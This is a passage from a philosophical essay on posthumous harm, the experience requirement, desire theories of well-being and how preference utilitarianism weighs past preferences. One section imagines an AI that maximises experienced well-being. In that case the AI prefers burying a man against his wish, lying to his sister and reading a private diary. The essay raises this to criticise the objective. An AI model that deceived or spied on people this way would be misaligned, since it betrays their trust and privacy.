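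The two views usually agree, though. Belshaw accepts that, contrived cases aside, undiscovered betrayals and slanders do not harm the living either. He asks us to imagine spending years on a book that flops after our death. Our experience would have been the same if it had done well. Scarre replies that this may beg the question by assuming that only the subjective side of well-being counts. The reply seems fair for this example. Belshaw can still rely on his claim about what the word "harm" means, but Feldman's distinction suggests that we can accept that claim and still ask whether the flop was *bad for* the author.

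### Misfortunes that nobody feels

Nagel's best-known counterexample to the experience requirement is a man whose friends betray him and mock him in secret, and whose acquaintances hide their contempt for him behind good manners. He never finds out, and nothing in his experience changes, so the requirement implies that none of this is a misfortune for him. Kagan developed the example into the case of the deceived businessman, whose wife is secretly unfaithful.

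Feinberg imagines that someone libels him, without his knowledge, among people whose good opinion he wants. He holds that this would injure him because he has an interest in a good reputation as such, in addition to his interests in avoiding hurt feelings, embarrassment and financial loss. The example separates the loss of reputation from its usual consequences.

A defender of the requirement can reply that the businessman's life has gone worse but he himself is no worse off, much as Belliotti separates the value of Zed's biography from harm to Zed. A defender can also reply that people rarely manage to imagine these cases as described. Real affairs tend to be discovered, and real contempt shows in small ways, so we may be reacting to harms that the story has ruled out.

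Robert Nozick's experience machine is harder to dismiss on the second ground, because the machine controls everything the person experiences. In this thought experiment, neuropsychologists stimulate someone's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is really floating in a tank. Many people judge that her life would be better for her if it felt exactly the same but she really did write the novel and make the friend. If the requirement is true, the two lives are equally good for her.

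### From the betrayed man to the dead

Aristotle's remark about the dead man and the unaware living man suggests an argument that Heathwood sets out in two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on their experience.
2. If that is possible, then an event that occurs after a person's death can be bad for them.
3. So an event that occurs after a person's death can be bad for them.

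Nagel's and Nozick's cases support premise 1, which needs only one successful counterexample to the experience requirement. Premise 2 gets less attention. Feinberg thought the law rarely recognised that defamation could injure the dead, apparently because of a maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. If this maxim is someone's only objection to posthumous harm, premise 2 holds for them, and they must accept posthumous harm if they give up the maxim. But the betrayed man differs from a dead man in at least two ways, since he exists and could have found out about the betrayal.

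The possibility of finding out doesn't seem to matter much. Suppose the man's friends wait to ridicule him until he is alone in mid-ocean, on a boat that has a broken radio and will sink before he reaches land. He can't learn what they are saying. If ridicule in the next room was a misfortune for him, this seems to be one as well.

Whether a person must exist to be harmed is a harder question. Suppose instead that the boat sinks an hour before the ridicule starts. Some people will think this makes no important difference, but anyone who accepts the existence requirement will think it decisive. Premise 1 is only that unfelt misfortunes are possible, so it can't settle the disagreement. For that, we need to know what makes them misfortunes.

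One explanation is that the man wanted his friends to respect him, and they did not. A desire like this can go unfulfilled after his death as well as before. Another explanation is that he was living among people who despised him, so the friendships he valued were never real. This second explanation does not extend to the dead, because if his friends turn against him only after the boat sinks, his friendships were real while he had them. Many people who reject the experience machine seem to care about something similar, being in contact with reality while they live. They can consistently accept premise 1 and reject premise 2.

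A version of the argument that does reach the dead would therefore go something like this:

1. Secret ridicule is bad for Nagel's man although it never affects his experience.
2. It is bad for him because it frustrates a desire that matters to him.
3. Events after a person's death can frustrate such desires in the same way.
4. A person need not exist when the frustrating event occurs, so long as the misfortune falls on them while they are alive.
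5. So events after a person's death can be bad for them.

Step 4 is Pitcher's and Feinberg's answer to the problem of the missing subject, and it shares that answer's awkward dating of harms. Step 2 is the main addition. It does not require a full desire theory of well-being, since frustrated desires might be one of several kinds of misfortune. But Nagel never said that betrayal is bad because the victim doesn't want it. If betrayal and ridicule are bad for people whatever they want, they may still be bad for people after death, but a defender of this view will have as much trouble dating the harm as Levenbook does with degradation.

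### Distance in time and distance in space

Another way to support the step from the living to the dead is to compare time with space. Before he opens his fridge, a man can want it to contain milk, and he can want his brother in another city to be alive. What happens in those places satisfies or frustrates his preferences, even though he is not there. The comparison suggests that he doesn't have to be present at the time either.

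Someone could object that he cares only about his own mental states, such as the experience of finding the milk or hearing from his brother. But then he would have to be indifferent to an assault on someone he loves, as long as he never found out about it.

The comparison works well against the claim that a preference cannot be satisfied or frustrated at a time when its holder doesn't exist, but less well as an argument about harm. The man in another city lives apart from his brother, but they exist at the same time, and news of the brother could reach him. A dead man doesn't exist at the later time, and nothing that happens then can affect him. To treat these two kinds of absence alike, we have to assume that existing only at an earlier time is no more of a barrier to suffering a misfortune than existing only at another place. Eternalists may find that assumption natural, but it is close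 to what the argument was supposed to show.

### What surveys and experiments have found

Philosophers disagree about how widely people believe in posthumous harm. Heathwood's impression is that most people deny it, whereas Belshaw, in *Posthumous harms*, writes that many seem to believe in it. No representative survey appears to ask the question directly.

The closest evidence comes from Rozin and Stellar's *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009). They gave undergraduates short life stories, some good and some bad, and asked how good and how happy each life was. Each story had two versions, one ending at death and one adding a reversal of fortune afterwards. The posthumous events changed the ratings of both quality and happiness, although Rozin and Stellar had thought an effect on happiness unlikely.

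That second result calls for caution, because a posthumous event cannot change how happy someone felt. The students may have been rating how fitting or successful the whole story was, rather than how well the person fared. They also saw both versions of each life, which may have suggested that the ending ought to matter. People may also think of the dead as partly aware. Across seven studies in *How people perceive the minds of the dead*, Doyle and Gray found that people attribute a richer mind to the dead when the death was more conscious, for instance when the person died awake rather than in a coma. Someone who half-imagines that the dead still notice things can believe in posthumous harm without giving up the experience requirement.

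Studies of unfelt misfortune in living people are more informative. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, asked people about a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despise him. Participants rated him before and after learning of the deception. His state of mind had the most influence on their ratings, whichever term they used, but the deception affected ratings of "doing well" and "good life" more than ratings of "happy". Across the studies, about two thirds of participants completely ignored external conditions when judging whether someone was happy. The experience requirement is much more plausible as a claim about happiness than about well-being, which may explain why it seems obvious to some people and false to others.

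In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues compared happiness with getting what one wants. They recruited 1,253 people online, and each read one description of Richard, a painter, investor or footballer, and rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7. When only his happiness varied, the average rating rose from 3.86 to 6.68. When only his wishes varied, it rose from 5.59 if he had never wanted his career to 6.55 if he always had. In a second study, with 1,128 people, the average rating was 5.57 for someone who was happy without having what they wanted and 3.71 for someone who had what they wanted but was unhappy.

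These participants apparently thought that getting what one wants does a person some good even when happiness stays the same, but that happiness matters much more. But the people in the stories generally knew whether they had what they wanted, so the studies do not test cases where a person's desire is frustrated and they never find out.

Researchers have run the most experiments on the experience machine, and they agree least about it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. Some gave reasons showing that they had not accepted the scenario as described. The students may also have had a status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard had tested for this bias by telling participants that they were already in a machine and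 asking whether they wanted to leave. When real life would be worse, only 3 of 24 chose to leave.

That comparison exaggerates the bias, because few people would leave a pleasant life for a worse one. Basil Smith objected that leaving would also mean losing existing relationships. Weijers tried to remove such distractions by asking what should be done by Boris, a stranger who had lived both in a machine and in reality. In an earlier version of this test, 75 of 124 students thought that Boris should connect to the machine. Weijers concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only mental states matter.

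Philosophers may not be immune to the same influences. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a survey in which 77 per cent of philosophers said they would not enter the machine, but *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that expertise does not protect them from bias. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, disputes the conclusion that such experiments do not count against hedonism. His view has some support. Hedonism implies that the machine would be better for Boris, since it offered him far more enjoyable experiences, yet about 40 per cent of the students did not recommend it to him. Some of them, however, may have been thinking of something other than his welfare.

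People are not very consistent about the general principle either. Weijers reports that non-philosophers answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience in any way can make their lives go worse, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their backs. His evidence is informal, but it is a good reason not to settle the matter by asking people whether they accept the experience requirement.

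### An objective built on experience

Suppose a designer gives an AI system the objective of maximising people's experienced well-being, and a hospital uses the system to decide what to do with Zed's body. Zed wanted to be cremated. Nobody alive cares whether the body is buried or cremated, but burial would save a clerk ten minutes of tedious paperwork. The system should then choose burial, because its objective gives Zed's wish no direct weight, and even the clerk's slight boredom outweighs it.

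If Zed's sister would grieve over the burial, her grief counts. But the system could prevent that grief either by cremating Zed or by burying him and telling her he was cremated. If she never learns the truth and no one's experience differs in any other way, the objective ranks the two acts equally. Once the clerk's ten minutes are also counted, it ranks the lie higher.

The living have no more protection than Zed against things they never find out. If the system reads a woman's private diary and this doesn't affect her experience, the intrusion doesn't lower its score. An objective that is officially about preferences can have much the same defect if the system learns from users' ratings, because users can only mark the system down for what they notice.

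A designer might want an AI to ignore the wishes of the dead but still protect the living from secret betrayal. The experience requirement cannot justify that combination, because it implies that neither the dead nor people who never discover a betrayal are harmed. The designer would have to argue instead that a person must exist at the time to be harmed but need not know about it.

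## Which wishes about the time after death bear on a person's welfare?

Pitcher's case for posthumous harm relies on the claim that it is bad for people not to get what they want, even if they never find out. If this is true of every desire, far too many events are good or bad for people. Most desire theorists therefore limit which desires count. Some limits make no difference to the dead, and others exclude them altogether.

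One way to limit which desires count toward welfare is to exclude desires for stupid or immoral things. Heathwood mentions a person who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass and another who wants to set fire to a cat for fun. If it is no harm to miss out on such things, a desire theorist can follow David Papineau and ignore desires for things unworthy of desire. This would exclude few wishes about the time after death, because there is nothing unworthy about wanting cremation or wanting a niece to inherit one's house. Desires that are remote from a person's life, or that the person has given up, are harder for a desire theory to handle.

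### Desires remote from one's life

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never learns of it. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. If his desire is as strong as Zed's desire for cremation, the theory also implies that the recovery is worth as much to Parfit as cremation would have been to Zed.

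Critics of desire theories have used a similar case, in which Sheila, an environmentalist, passively hopes that a rare foreign squirrel will avoid extinction. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) replies that such cases show only that the theory needs a restriction, perhaps to desires about the person's own "life story". Parfit similarly recommended ignoring desires that are not about the person or the person's life. Zed's wish seems to meet this restriction, since what happens to his remains is intuitively about him, while the stranger's recovery is not about Parfit.

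That intuition is hard to replace with a test. We can't just ask whether the desire mentions the person, because Sheila could want to have lived on a planet that keeps its squirrels. We also can't count only "self-interested" desires, because to identify those we would already need to know what is in people's interests.

Douglas Portmore, who thinks frustrated desires cannot explain posthumous harm, argues that nobody has plausibly explained which desires concern one's own life in a way that includes the desire for prestige after death. Reputation is hard to classify because it consists of what other people think. After a century none of them will have met the person, but their thoughts are still about that person. Portmore's objection doesn't show that Zed's cremation falls outside his life, since a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. But a theorist who draws the boundary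 by intuition, case by case, cannot then cite the theory as independent evidence that the dead can be harmed.

Heathwood also considers counting aims instead of desires. Parfit does nothing to bring about the stranger's recovery, so it isn't one of his aims. Zed does something to bring about his cremation, if only by telling people he wants it.

This version sorts wishes differently. If Sheila spends twenty years raising money for the squirrel, its survival becomes one of her aims, even though it is no more about her than before. A man who badly wants his letters burned but is too embarrassed to mention it has no such aim, so he loses nothing when his heirs publish them. It is also unclear how much a person has to do for a wish to count as an aim. If telling someone is enough for Zed, Parfit could gain a stake in the stranger's health by telling a nurse that he hopes the stranger recovers.

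Mark Overvold holds that a desire bears on a person's self-interest only if it is for something that requires the person to exist when it happens. A novelist's wish to write the last chapter herself meets this condition, but her wish for readers to admire the book does not, because they can admire it without her. The condition rules out every wish about the time after a person's death, since anything that happens then can happen without that person.

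Overvold's rule also seems to exclude a good deal that happens during life. Nagel's betrayed man wanted his friends to respect him. Friends can respect or ridicule a man after he is dead, so the rule implies that their ridicule was no misfortune for him even while he lived. A defender could say that the man really wanted respect *while he was alive*, which does require him to exist. But Parfit could equally want the stranger to recover while Parfit is alive. The rule would then count the kind of case that the restrictions are supposed to exclude.

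Benjamin Kultgen gives a different reason for excluding everything after death. If posthumous harms exist, a person whose life went extremely well could suffer small ones for so long that her life turns out not to have been worth living. Suppose her life had a value of 100 when she died, and each later harm lowers that value by 0.01. After 10,001 harms, the total is below zero. Kultgen concludes that rejecting posthumous harm is the best option.

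The force of this argument depends on how the harms add up. On the simple desire theory, each desire counts once, according to its strength. If the woman wanted nobody ever to disturb her grave, the first disturbance frustrates her desire completely and the next thousand add nothing. The harms grow without limit only if she had a separate desire for each year or event, and even then a theorist could divide the strength of her concern among those desires instead of counting it in full for each one. By this measure, a happy woman who cared mainly about what would happen after her death could still have a bad life. That result is uncomfortable, but less absurd than the idea that endless trifles could ruin any life.

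### Desires that people give up

Richard Brandt gives an example about a living person, his six-year-old son, who decides that he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thinks we hardly need to consider this desire when planning for the boy's lifetime well-being, and adds that "we pay no attention to our own past desires."

Brandt's example also applies to the dead, though he was not thinking about them, because anyone with a desire about the time after their death will no longer have it by then. If the ride doesn't matter at fifty simply because the desire has gone, then cremation doesn't matter to Zed either.

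Portmore's main argument against explaining posthumous harm by frustrated desires builds on this problem. It goes roughly like this:

1. A plausible desire theory must exclude desires like the boy's.
2. To exclude them, it must count only desires that are independent of the future, meaning that whether they are satisfied does not depend on what happens later.
3. Desires about what happens after one's death always depend on what happens later.
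4. So no plausible desire theory allows for posthumous harm.

Portmore concludes that even people who accept a desire theory of well-being should give up the standard account of posthumous harm. His argument is no stronger than its second step, and a desire theorist can deal with the roller coaster example in several other ways.

### Requiring the desire and its object to coincide

Concurrentism holds that an event satisfies or frustrates a desire, in the sense that matters for welfare, only if the person still has the desire when the event occurs. If someone wants dry weather for tomorrow's match, rain is bad for her only if she still wants it dry during the match. The grown man no longer wants the roller-coaster ride, so on this view he loses nothing by missing it. Zed has no desires by the time the mortician starts work, so concurrentism implies that burying him does not frustrate his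 desire in a way that harms him.

Much of the appeal of desire theories comes from the thought that what is good for people must be something they care about. Under concurrentism this holds at every moment, so nobody can benefit from something while indifferent to it.

Dale Dorsey objects that concurrentism draws an arbitrary line. Desire theorists already accept that an event can benefit people who never experience it, such as a parent who wants her children to succeed and never hears that they have. If distance in space doesn't matter, Dorsey sees no reason why distance in time should. The comparison between space and time works better here than it did against the existence requirement, because concurrentism also applies to people who are alive both when they have the desire and when the desired event happens. Dorsey holds that the satisfaction of a desire is good for people at the times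 when they have the desire, so his view also implies that nobody receives a benefit at a moment when they don't care about it.

In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner also rejects concurrentism. He considers a person who wants fame today, becomes famous tomorrow, and by then no longer wants it. A concurrentist has to say that the fame does not improve this person's well-being. Bruckner argues that satisfying a desire can affect people's well-being even after they stop having it. Intuitions about this example probably differ, and may depend on whether we picture someone who has thought better of fame or someone who worked for it for years and is now just tired.

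### Desires conditional on their own persistence

A woman may want to go for a walk this evening, but only if she still feels like it then. Her desire is conditional on its own persistence. If she no longer feels like it, the desire is cancelled, and staying at home neither satisfies nor frustrates it. Brandt's son presumably wanted his roller coaster ride in the same way. But Zed's desire for cremation wasn't conditional in this way, since he couldn't still want it once he was dead. A desire theorist can therefore disregard the son's desire and still count Zed's.

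David Boonin defends posthumous harm partly on these grounds. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker, 2024) examines his defence using the example of Chris, who for years wants to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week before, his tastes start to change, and on the day he wants easy listening, which his friends play. If his old desire was conditional on his still having it that day, it has lapsed and his friends have not harmed him.

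But people also abandon desires that were not conditional in this way. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to become a poet, whether or not he would still want it as an adult. Someone who wants to remain a Buddhist in old age doesn't usually mean "unless I convert". Heathwood imagines asking Brandt's son at six whether he wants the ride at fifty even if he no longer wants it then, and getting a resounding "Yes!" It still seems implausible that missing the ride would harm him at all at fifty.

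Boonin distinguishes harm to a person's life as a whole from harm to the rest of that life. If Chris's desire for rock was unconditional, playing easy listening harms his life as a whole but benefits the rest of it. Boonin finds this conclusion acceptable, and thinks we resist it only because we are thinking about the rest of Chris's life.

Suppose Chris wanted rock with strength 8 and now wants easy listening with strength 5. On the simple desire theory, easy listening contributes 5 − 8 = −3 to his life as a whole, and rock contributes 8 − 5 = 3. Boonin is therefore committed to saying that Chris's life as a whole would go better if his friends played music he no longer wants to hear. Boonin could reply that when the two kinds of harm conflict, friends should usually give priority to the rest of Chris's life. This reply would also explain why Zed's old desire matters more than Chris's, since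 Zed has no remaining life to consider.

Asker's main counterexample removes that competition. Andy is about to turn eighty and wants exactly one poem recited at his party. At first he wants Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", but after careful thought he decides on her "On Aging" instead. Neither desire is conditional on his still having it at the party. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about anything as complex as poetry. If the two desires were equally strong, Boonin's theory implies that it makes no difference to Andy's welfare which poem his family reads. Asker thinks they should read "On Aging", and that Andy would have a reasonable complaint if they did not. The remaining-life sense of harm can't explain this, because neither poem satisfies any desire in the rest of his life. The same problem arises after death in the case of Alex, who makes the same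 choice about a poem for his funeral.

### Changing one's mind and dying

Asker's explanation is that Andy abandoned his desire for "Still I Rise", whereas the stroke merely ended his desire for "On Aging". She defends the principle that an event harms someone if it frustrates a desire they did not abandon before the time the desire concerns.

In Asker's sense, people abandon a desire when they change their minds about it, consciously or not. Death and a sudden loss of mental capacity do not count as changes of mind. Zed's burial therefore harms him, but nothing Chris's friends do counts as harm under the principle. Only an actual change of mind matters, so Zed's wish still stands even if he would have stopped wanting cremation had he lived another month.

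Asker supports the distinction between abandoning a desire and losing it by comparing desires with promises and wills. If a gallery owner promises to show an artist's work "no matter what", and the artist later says not to bother, the promise no longer binds the gallery owner. If parents replace a will that divided their estate equally, only the new will counts. But nobody thinks a will lapses because the person who made it has died.

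Luper defended a similar line earlier, in *Past Desires and the Dead*. Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires that we no longer care about. Luper argues that Parfit can hold this without concluding that it doesn't matter how later events affect the desires of the dead. The dead no longer care about anything, but Luper argues that the inference from this to the conclusion is subtly equivocal. The equivocation could lie in the phrase "no longer care". A convert to Christianity no longer cares about remaining a Buddhist because she has turned away from that ideal, while Zed never turned away from anything. Luper also has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires that living people have given up.

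Boonin considered the same restriction and rejected it as ad hoc. He sees no reason why a desire should still matter to a person's welfare if they lose it involuntarily but not if they abandon it. Heathwood's version of Brandt's example supports Boonin. In it, the boy loses interest in roller coasters because he hits his head. He never changes his mind, but it still seems that we can ignore the desire on his fiftieth birthday.

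The blow to the head and Andy's stroke look like the same kind of event, yet they prompt opposite judgements. This may be because Andy reached his decision as an adult, after careful thought, while the boy's plan was a whim. Or it may be because the man of fifty has his own views about how to spend the day, while Andy has none about poetry. If either explanation is right, Zed resembles Andy more than the boy. But in that case, how a person lost the desire isn't the only thing that matters, and Asker's principle needs at least one more condition.

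Portmore also has two objections to restrictions of this kind. First, suppose that Alex keeps switching between the two poems and happens to die while he prefers "On Aging". It seems arbitrary for his welfare to depend on when he dies. Second, suppose that someone works towards a goal for decades and then drops it in a sudden infatuation with something else. It seems odd for the brief infatuation to cancel all those years of wanting and effort.

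Asker replies that her principle states only a sufficient condition for harm, so it does not rule out harm to the person who dropped the lifelong goal. She suggests adding a requirement that the desire be long-standing and stable, so that the principle does not find harm where Alex's passing preference fails. This is enough to show that some posthumous harms exist, which is her aim. It is not enough for judging how well a whole life went, because a sufficient condition leaves open how to treat the desires that don't meet it.

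Parfit's story of a nineteenth-century Russian also makes it harder to separate wishes that bear on a person's welfare from those that don't. A young socialist expects to inherit vast estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he does ask. Many people feel that she should keep her promise, which suggests that a change of mind does not always cancel an earlier wish.

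Asker thinks the wife's reason comes from the good the land would do for the poor. If the young man had wanted to keep the land and had later become generous, a promise to stop him giving it away would seem to have much less force. The reversed case is good evidence for this view, though the promise might still have some force in both versions.

Parfit suggested that the young idealist and the older landowner may be different selves. On this view, a self is a stretch of life unified by many direct psychological connections, such as shared memories, desires and goals. If so, the landowner cannot release his wife from her promise, because she made it to someone else.

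In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch compares past selves with the dead. In one example, Viola has kept a secret diary, and it seems wrong for Steve to read it two days after she dies. Munch argues that if we accept this, and accept that past selves can matter morally, then an old man who wants everyone to know about his past may owe privacy to the young man he once was, who did not want this. The argument concerns obligations rather than welfare. But if a deep enough change of character resembles a death, it becomes harder to respect the wishes of the dead while dismissing every wish that a living person has outgrown.

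### Harms that are already in the past

Another response to the roller coaster case is to accept that the man is harmed but deny that anyone needs to care. Parfit imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have an equally painful one-hour operation tomorrow. He will remember neither. It seems reasonable for him to hope that he had the ten-hour operation, even though it involves much more pain. People seem to care less about harms that are behind them.

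If the harm of a frustrated desire falls at the time of the desire, missing the ride at fifty harms the boy of six. The man can then ignore that harm because it is past, like yesterday's operation. But by the same reasoning, Zed's burial harms him during his life, which is over by the time the mortician has to decide, so the harm is real but gives nobody a reason to cremate him. Heathwood suggests that this may be a pyrrhic victory for the defender of posthumous harm. The response also depends on when the harm occurs, which is disputed. If Zed suffers it on the day of the burial, it still lies ahead when the mortician decides.

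Heathwood mentions several ways to give past harms more weight. Parfit may reasonably prefer his own pain to be over, but it is not clear that someone else, such as his daughter, should prefer that he had ten hours of past pain rather than one hour of future pain. The preference may also make more sense for pain than for unfelt harms. And past harms might still matter, though less than future ones. Each suggestion helps Zed but may also give some weight to the boy's desire for a roller-coaster ride.

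Dorsey gives a more selective answer in *Prudence and past selves* (2018). He argues that a bias towards the present and future is defensible for some goods in a person's life, but that prudence is neutral about time when it comes to the success or failure of long-term projects. A man can reasonably be glad that yesterday's headache is over, but he still has reason to complete what he spent his thirties working towards.

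Dorsey's claim about projects fits Feinberg's founder, who spent thirty years on his institution, better than it fits Zed, whose wish for cremation was hardly a project. It also makes sense of Brandt's example, since a six-year-old's birthday plan is not a project either. But the claim is about people's reasons to care about their own past, so applying it to the dead requires adding that other people can have similar reasons on their behalf.

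### Five wishes compared

The table applies these restrictions to five people who have died. Zed told his sister that he wanted cremation. A widow left her house to a niece in her will. A judge spent her career earning a name for honesty and wanted to keep it. A historian spent years on a book and asked a colleague to write the missing chapter. Sheila passively hoped that the squirrel would survive. All five kept their wishes until they died, and none wanted the wish fulfilled only if they still held it. "Yes" means that the failure of the wish is bad for the person and gives others some reason to prevent it.

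| Desires that count | Cremation | Bequest | Good name | Finished book | Survival of a species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All desires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Desires about one's own life | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Probably | No |
| Aims one has acted on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Desires for events that require one to exist | No | No | No | No | No |
| Desires one still has when the time comes | No | No | No | No | No |
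| All except conditional desires that have lapsed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All except desires one has abandoned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All, but past harms give no reason to act | Harm only | Harm only | Harm only | Harm only | Harm only |
| The same, except for long-term projects | Harm only | Harm only | Yes | Yes | Harm only |

A desire theorist needs one restriction for remote desires and another for changed ones, so the rows have to be combined. The most defensible combination seems to be to count only desires about one's own life and to exclude any the person abandoned. The cremation wish then counts, as do probably the wishes about the good name and the book, but the squirrel wish does not. Whether the bequest counts depends on what the widow wanted. If she cared what became of the house she had spent her life paying for, her wish was partly about her own life. If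 she only wanted her niece to be comfortable, it was much more like Parfit's wish for the stranger.

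## Should a preference utilitarian count past preferences equally with present ones?

A father wanted his house to stay in the family, and he still wanted this when he died. His two children now own the house and want to sell it. Suppose the father's preference had a strength of 8, the children's have strengths of 3 and 4, and nobody else cares.

A preference utilitarian who decides that the father's wish was about his own life, and so bears on his welfare, still has to decide how much it counts against what other people want. If she gives it full weight, keeping the house satisfies preferences with a total strength of 8 and selling it satisfies 3 + 4 = 7, so the children should keep it. If she excludes it, the totals are 0 and 7, and they should sell. If she gives it half weight, the totals are 4 and 7, and they should still sell. Keeping the house is better only if the wish's weight $w$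 satisfies $8w > 7$, or $w > 0.875$, so discounting the wish by more than an eighth leads to the same decision as ignoring it.

### Preferences with two dates

R. M. Hare, who defended preference utilitarianism, classified preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A man caught in the rain who wants it to stop has a now-for-now preference. If he wants tomorrow to be dry, he has a now-for-then preference. Whatever he wants tomorrow about tomorrow's weather will be a then-for-then preference.

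Rønnow-Rasmussen adapts these labels and calls a past preference about the present a "past-for-now" preference. The father's wish is now one of these, and so is the wish of a living woman who used to want the house kept but has changed her mind. Treating two preferences "on a par" means letting only their strength determine which to satisfy. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers whether a preference utilitarian should treat past-for-now preferences on a par with present ones never, always or sometimes.

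The usual definition of preference utilitarianism seems to imply that it always should. A philosopher commenting on the forum post *What we owe the past* accepts that the theory, as generally understood, counts the preferences of past people, and finds the theory implausible. Utilitarians already appeal to preferences from other times when it helps their argument. Tomasik, for example, considers someone who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with a stranger. He argues that the preferences of the person's future selves also count, because utilitarianism includes the preferences of all organisms, not only those that exist now. A utilitarian who gives future preferences the same weight as present ones needs a reason to treat past ones differently.

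### Never

One reason for ignoring past preferences is that they supposedly cannot be satisfied. Satisfaction might be a relation between a preference and its object, and a relation might require both to exist at the same time. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that there would then be no real point in having preferences about what happens after one stops holding them, yet people have such preferences and others understand them. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then she has become too selfish to want to. We also know what it would mean to carry out a deathbed wish.

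A more interesting reason is that satisfying past preferences is possible but has no value. This needs support from a theory of value, and Rønnow-Rasmussen finds one that would provide it:

**AX1:** What has intrinsic value is the pleasure that accompanies the experienced fulfilment of preferences.

The father will never experience the fulfilment of his wish, so AX1 gives it no value. But AX1 is hard to accept for other reasons. If pleasure is valuable when it comes from getting what one wanted, it should also be valuable when it comes from an unexpected piece of music. Someone who agrees is no longer a pure preference utilitarian. AX1 also gives no value to satisfying "external" preferences, those about something other than one's own experiences, unless satisfying them brings pleasure. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he knows they are. He suspects that many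 of our preferences are like this, and that they are among those we are least ready to give up. If he is right, AX1 can't exclude the father's wish without also excluding many of the preferences that matter most to living people.

### Always

An unrestricted preference utilitarian would accept a different theory:

**AX2:** What has intrinsic value is that preferences are satisfied.

AX2 doesn't require anyone to experience the satisfaction, so it gives the father's wish its full strength of 8.

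Rønnow-Rasmussen objects to AX2 with a case about another family house. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling but is now somewhat interested in selling. Because her old preference was stronger, AX2 implies that, other things being equal, Tom should keep the house, against the current wishes of the only person who cares. Rønnow-Rasmussen is troubled that satisfying someone's past preference can make her experience the frustration of a present one.

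This is a good objection to counting every past preference, but a weaker objection to counting the preferences of the dead. Tom's sister abandoned her wish, but the father did not abandon his. Asker's distinction between abandoning a desire and merely losing it would explain why the sister's old wish no longer counts. To test whether it matters that a preference is past, we need an example in which nobody has changed their mind.

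His second case comes closer. Someone has to choose which of two worlds will go on existing. The first contains beings who wanted pleasure or other experiences and got them. In the second, everyone has died, but the things they wanted to exist after their deaths do exist. If the preferences of the dead are stronger in total, AX2 favours the second world. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counterintuitive, as most people probably would.

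Death may not explain the intuition, though. If the people in the second world were still alive but in a permanent dreamless sleep, with the things they wanted existing around them, it would still seem better to save the world where people enjoy their lives. We may be reacting to the idea that satisfaction nobody feels could outweigh satisfaction people do feel, which is a problem for AX2 whether or not the dead count. Rønnow-Rasmussen himself says it is less clear what to think when a past preference conflicts with a present one that is also external. If a dead ecologist wanted a remote valley left wild and a living one, who will never visit it, wants it planted with trees, the intuition about the two worlds is little help.

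### Sometimes, or for less

Most people who dislike both extremes will want to discount past preferences or count only some of them. Richard Brandt wrote that it can seem plausible not to "ignore past desires altogether", but as far as Rønnow-Rasmussen can tell, he never explained what he meant by "altogether". A preference utilitarian who gives the father's wish a weight of one half needs to explain why satisfying it is worth half as much as satisfying an equally strong present preference.

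Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no good answer to this question. Setting aside desires that people want satisfied only while they still have them does not settle it, because some past preferences are not conditional in this way. He doubts that any internal feature of the remaining preferences determines which ones deserve full weight.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also considers a rule on which satisfying a past preference has value only when it frustrates no present one. The father's wish would be worth 8 if his children didn't care about the house, and nothing if they did. He rejects the rule because he follows G. E. Moore in thinking that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, and so must be the same in every situation. Someone who doesn't share Moore's view could keep the rule, and even someone who does could use it to decide what to do, holding that the father's wish always has value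 but that the wishes of the living come first. That position is coherent but not utilitarian, because it would sometimes require people to bring about less value than they could.

He tentatively suggests treating the satisfaction of each preference as a different kind of value and judging each case on its merits. He admits that this would not work for utilitarians either, because they need a single kind of value to add up. He concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem.

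This argument does not affect some apparent discounts. If the children are only half sure that their father wanted the house kept, a utilitarian who maximises expected satisfaction will multiply 8 by one half. The discount reflects their uncertainty, so it disappears if they find a letter confirming his wish.

*Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* offers a more unusual argument against discounting desires because they are past. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. If a desire counts for less once it is past, its ethical weight will sometimes depend on how fast the person who has to act is travelling, and that person could escape obligations by travelling fast enough. This rules out any discount that depends on which events are simultaneous, but it doesn't rule out every discount. All observers agree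 that one event came before another if light from the first could have reached the second, and light from the father's last days could easily have reached his children when they came to sell. A utilitarian could discount only preferences that are past in this sense, but she would still have to explain why being past matters.

### How long someone held the preference

Counting preferences purely by strength also ignores duration. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* describes a wall that someone will paint long after the only two people who cared about its colour have died. Alice and Bob each lived for two hours. Alice wanted the wall yellow the whole time, while Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. All three desires were equally strong. If duration doesn't matter, the three colours are equally good. The essay argues that this would be unfair to Alice, since yellow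 would give her everything she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted over his life. It concludes that, other things being equal, a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person had it, so yellow counts twice as much as blue or green.

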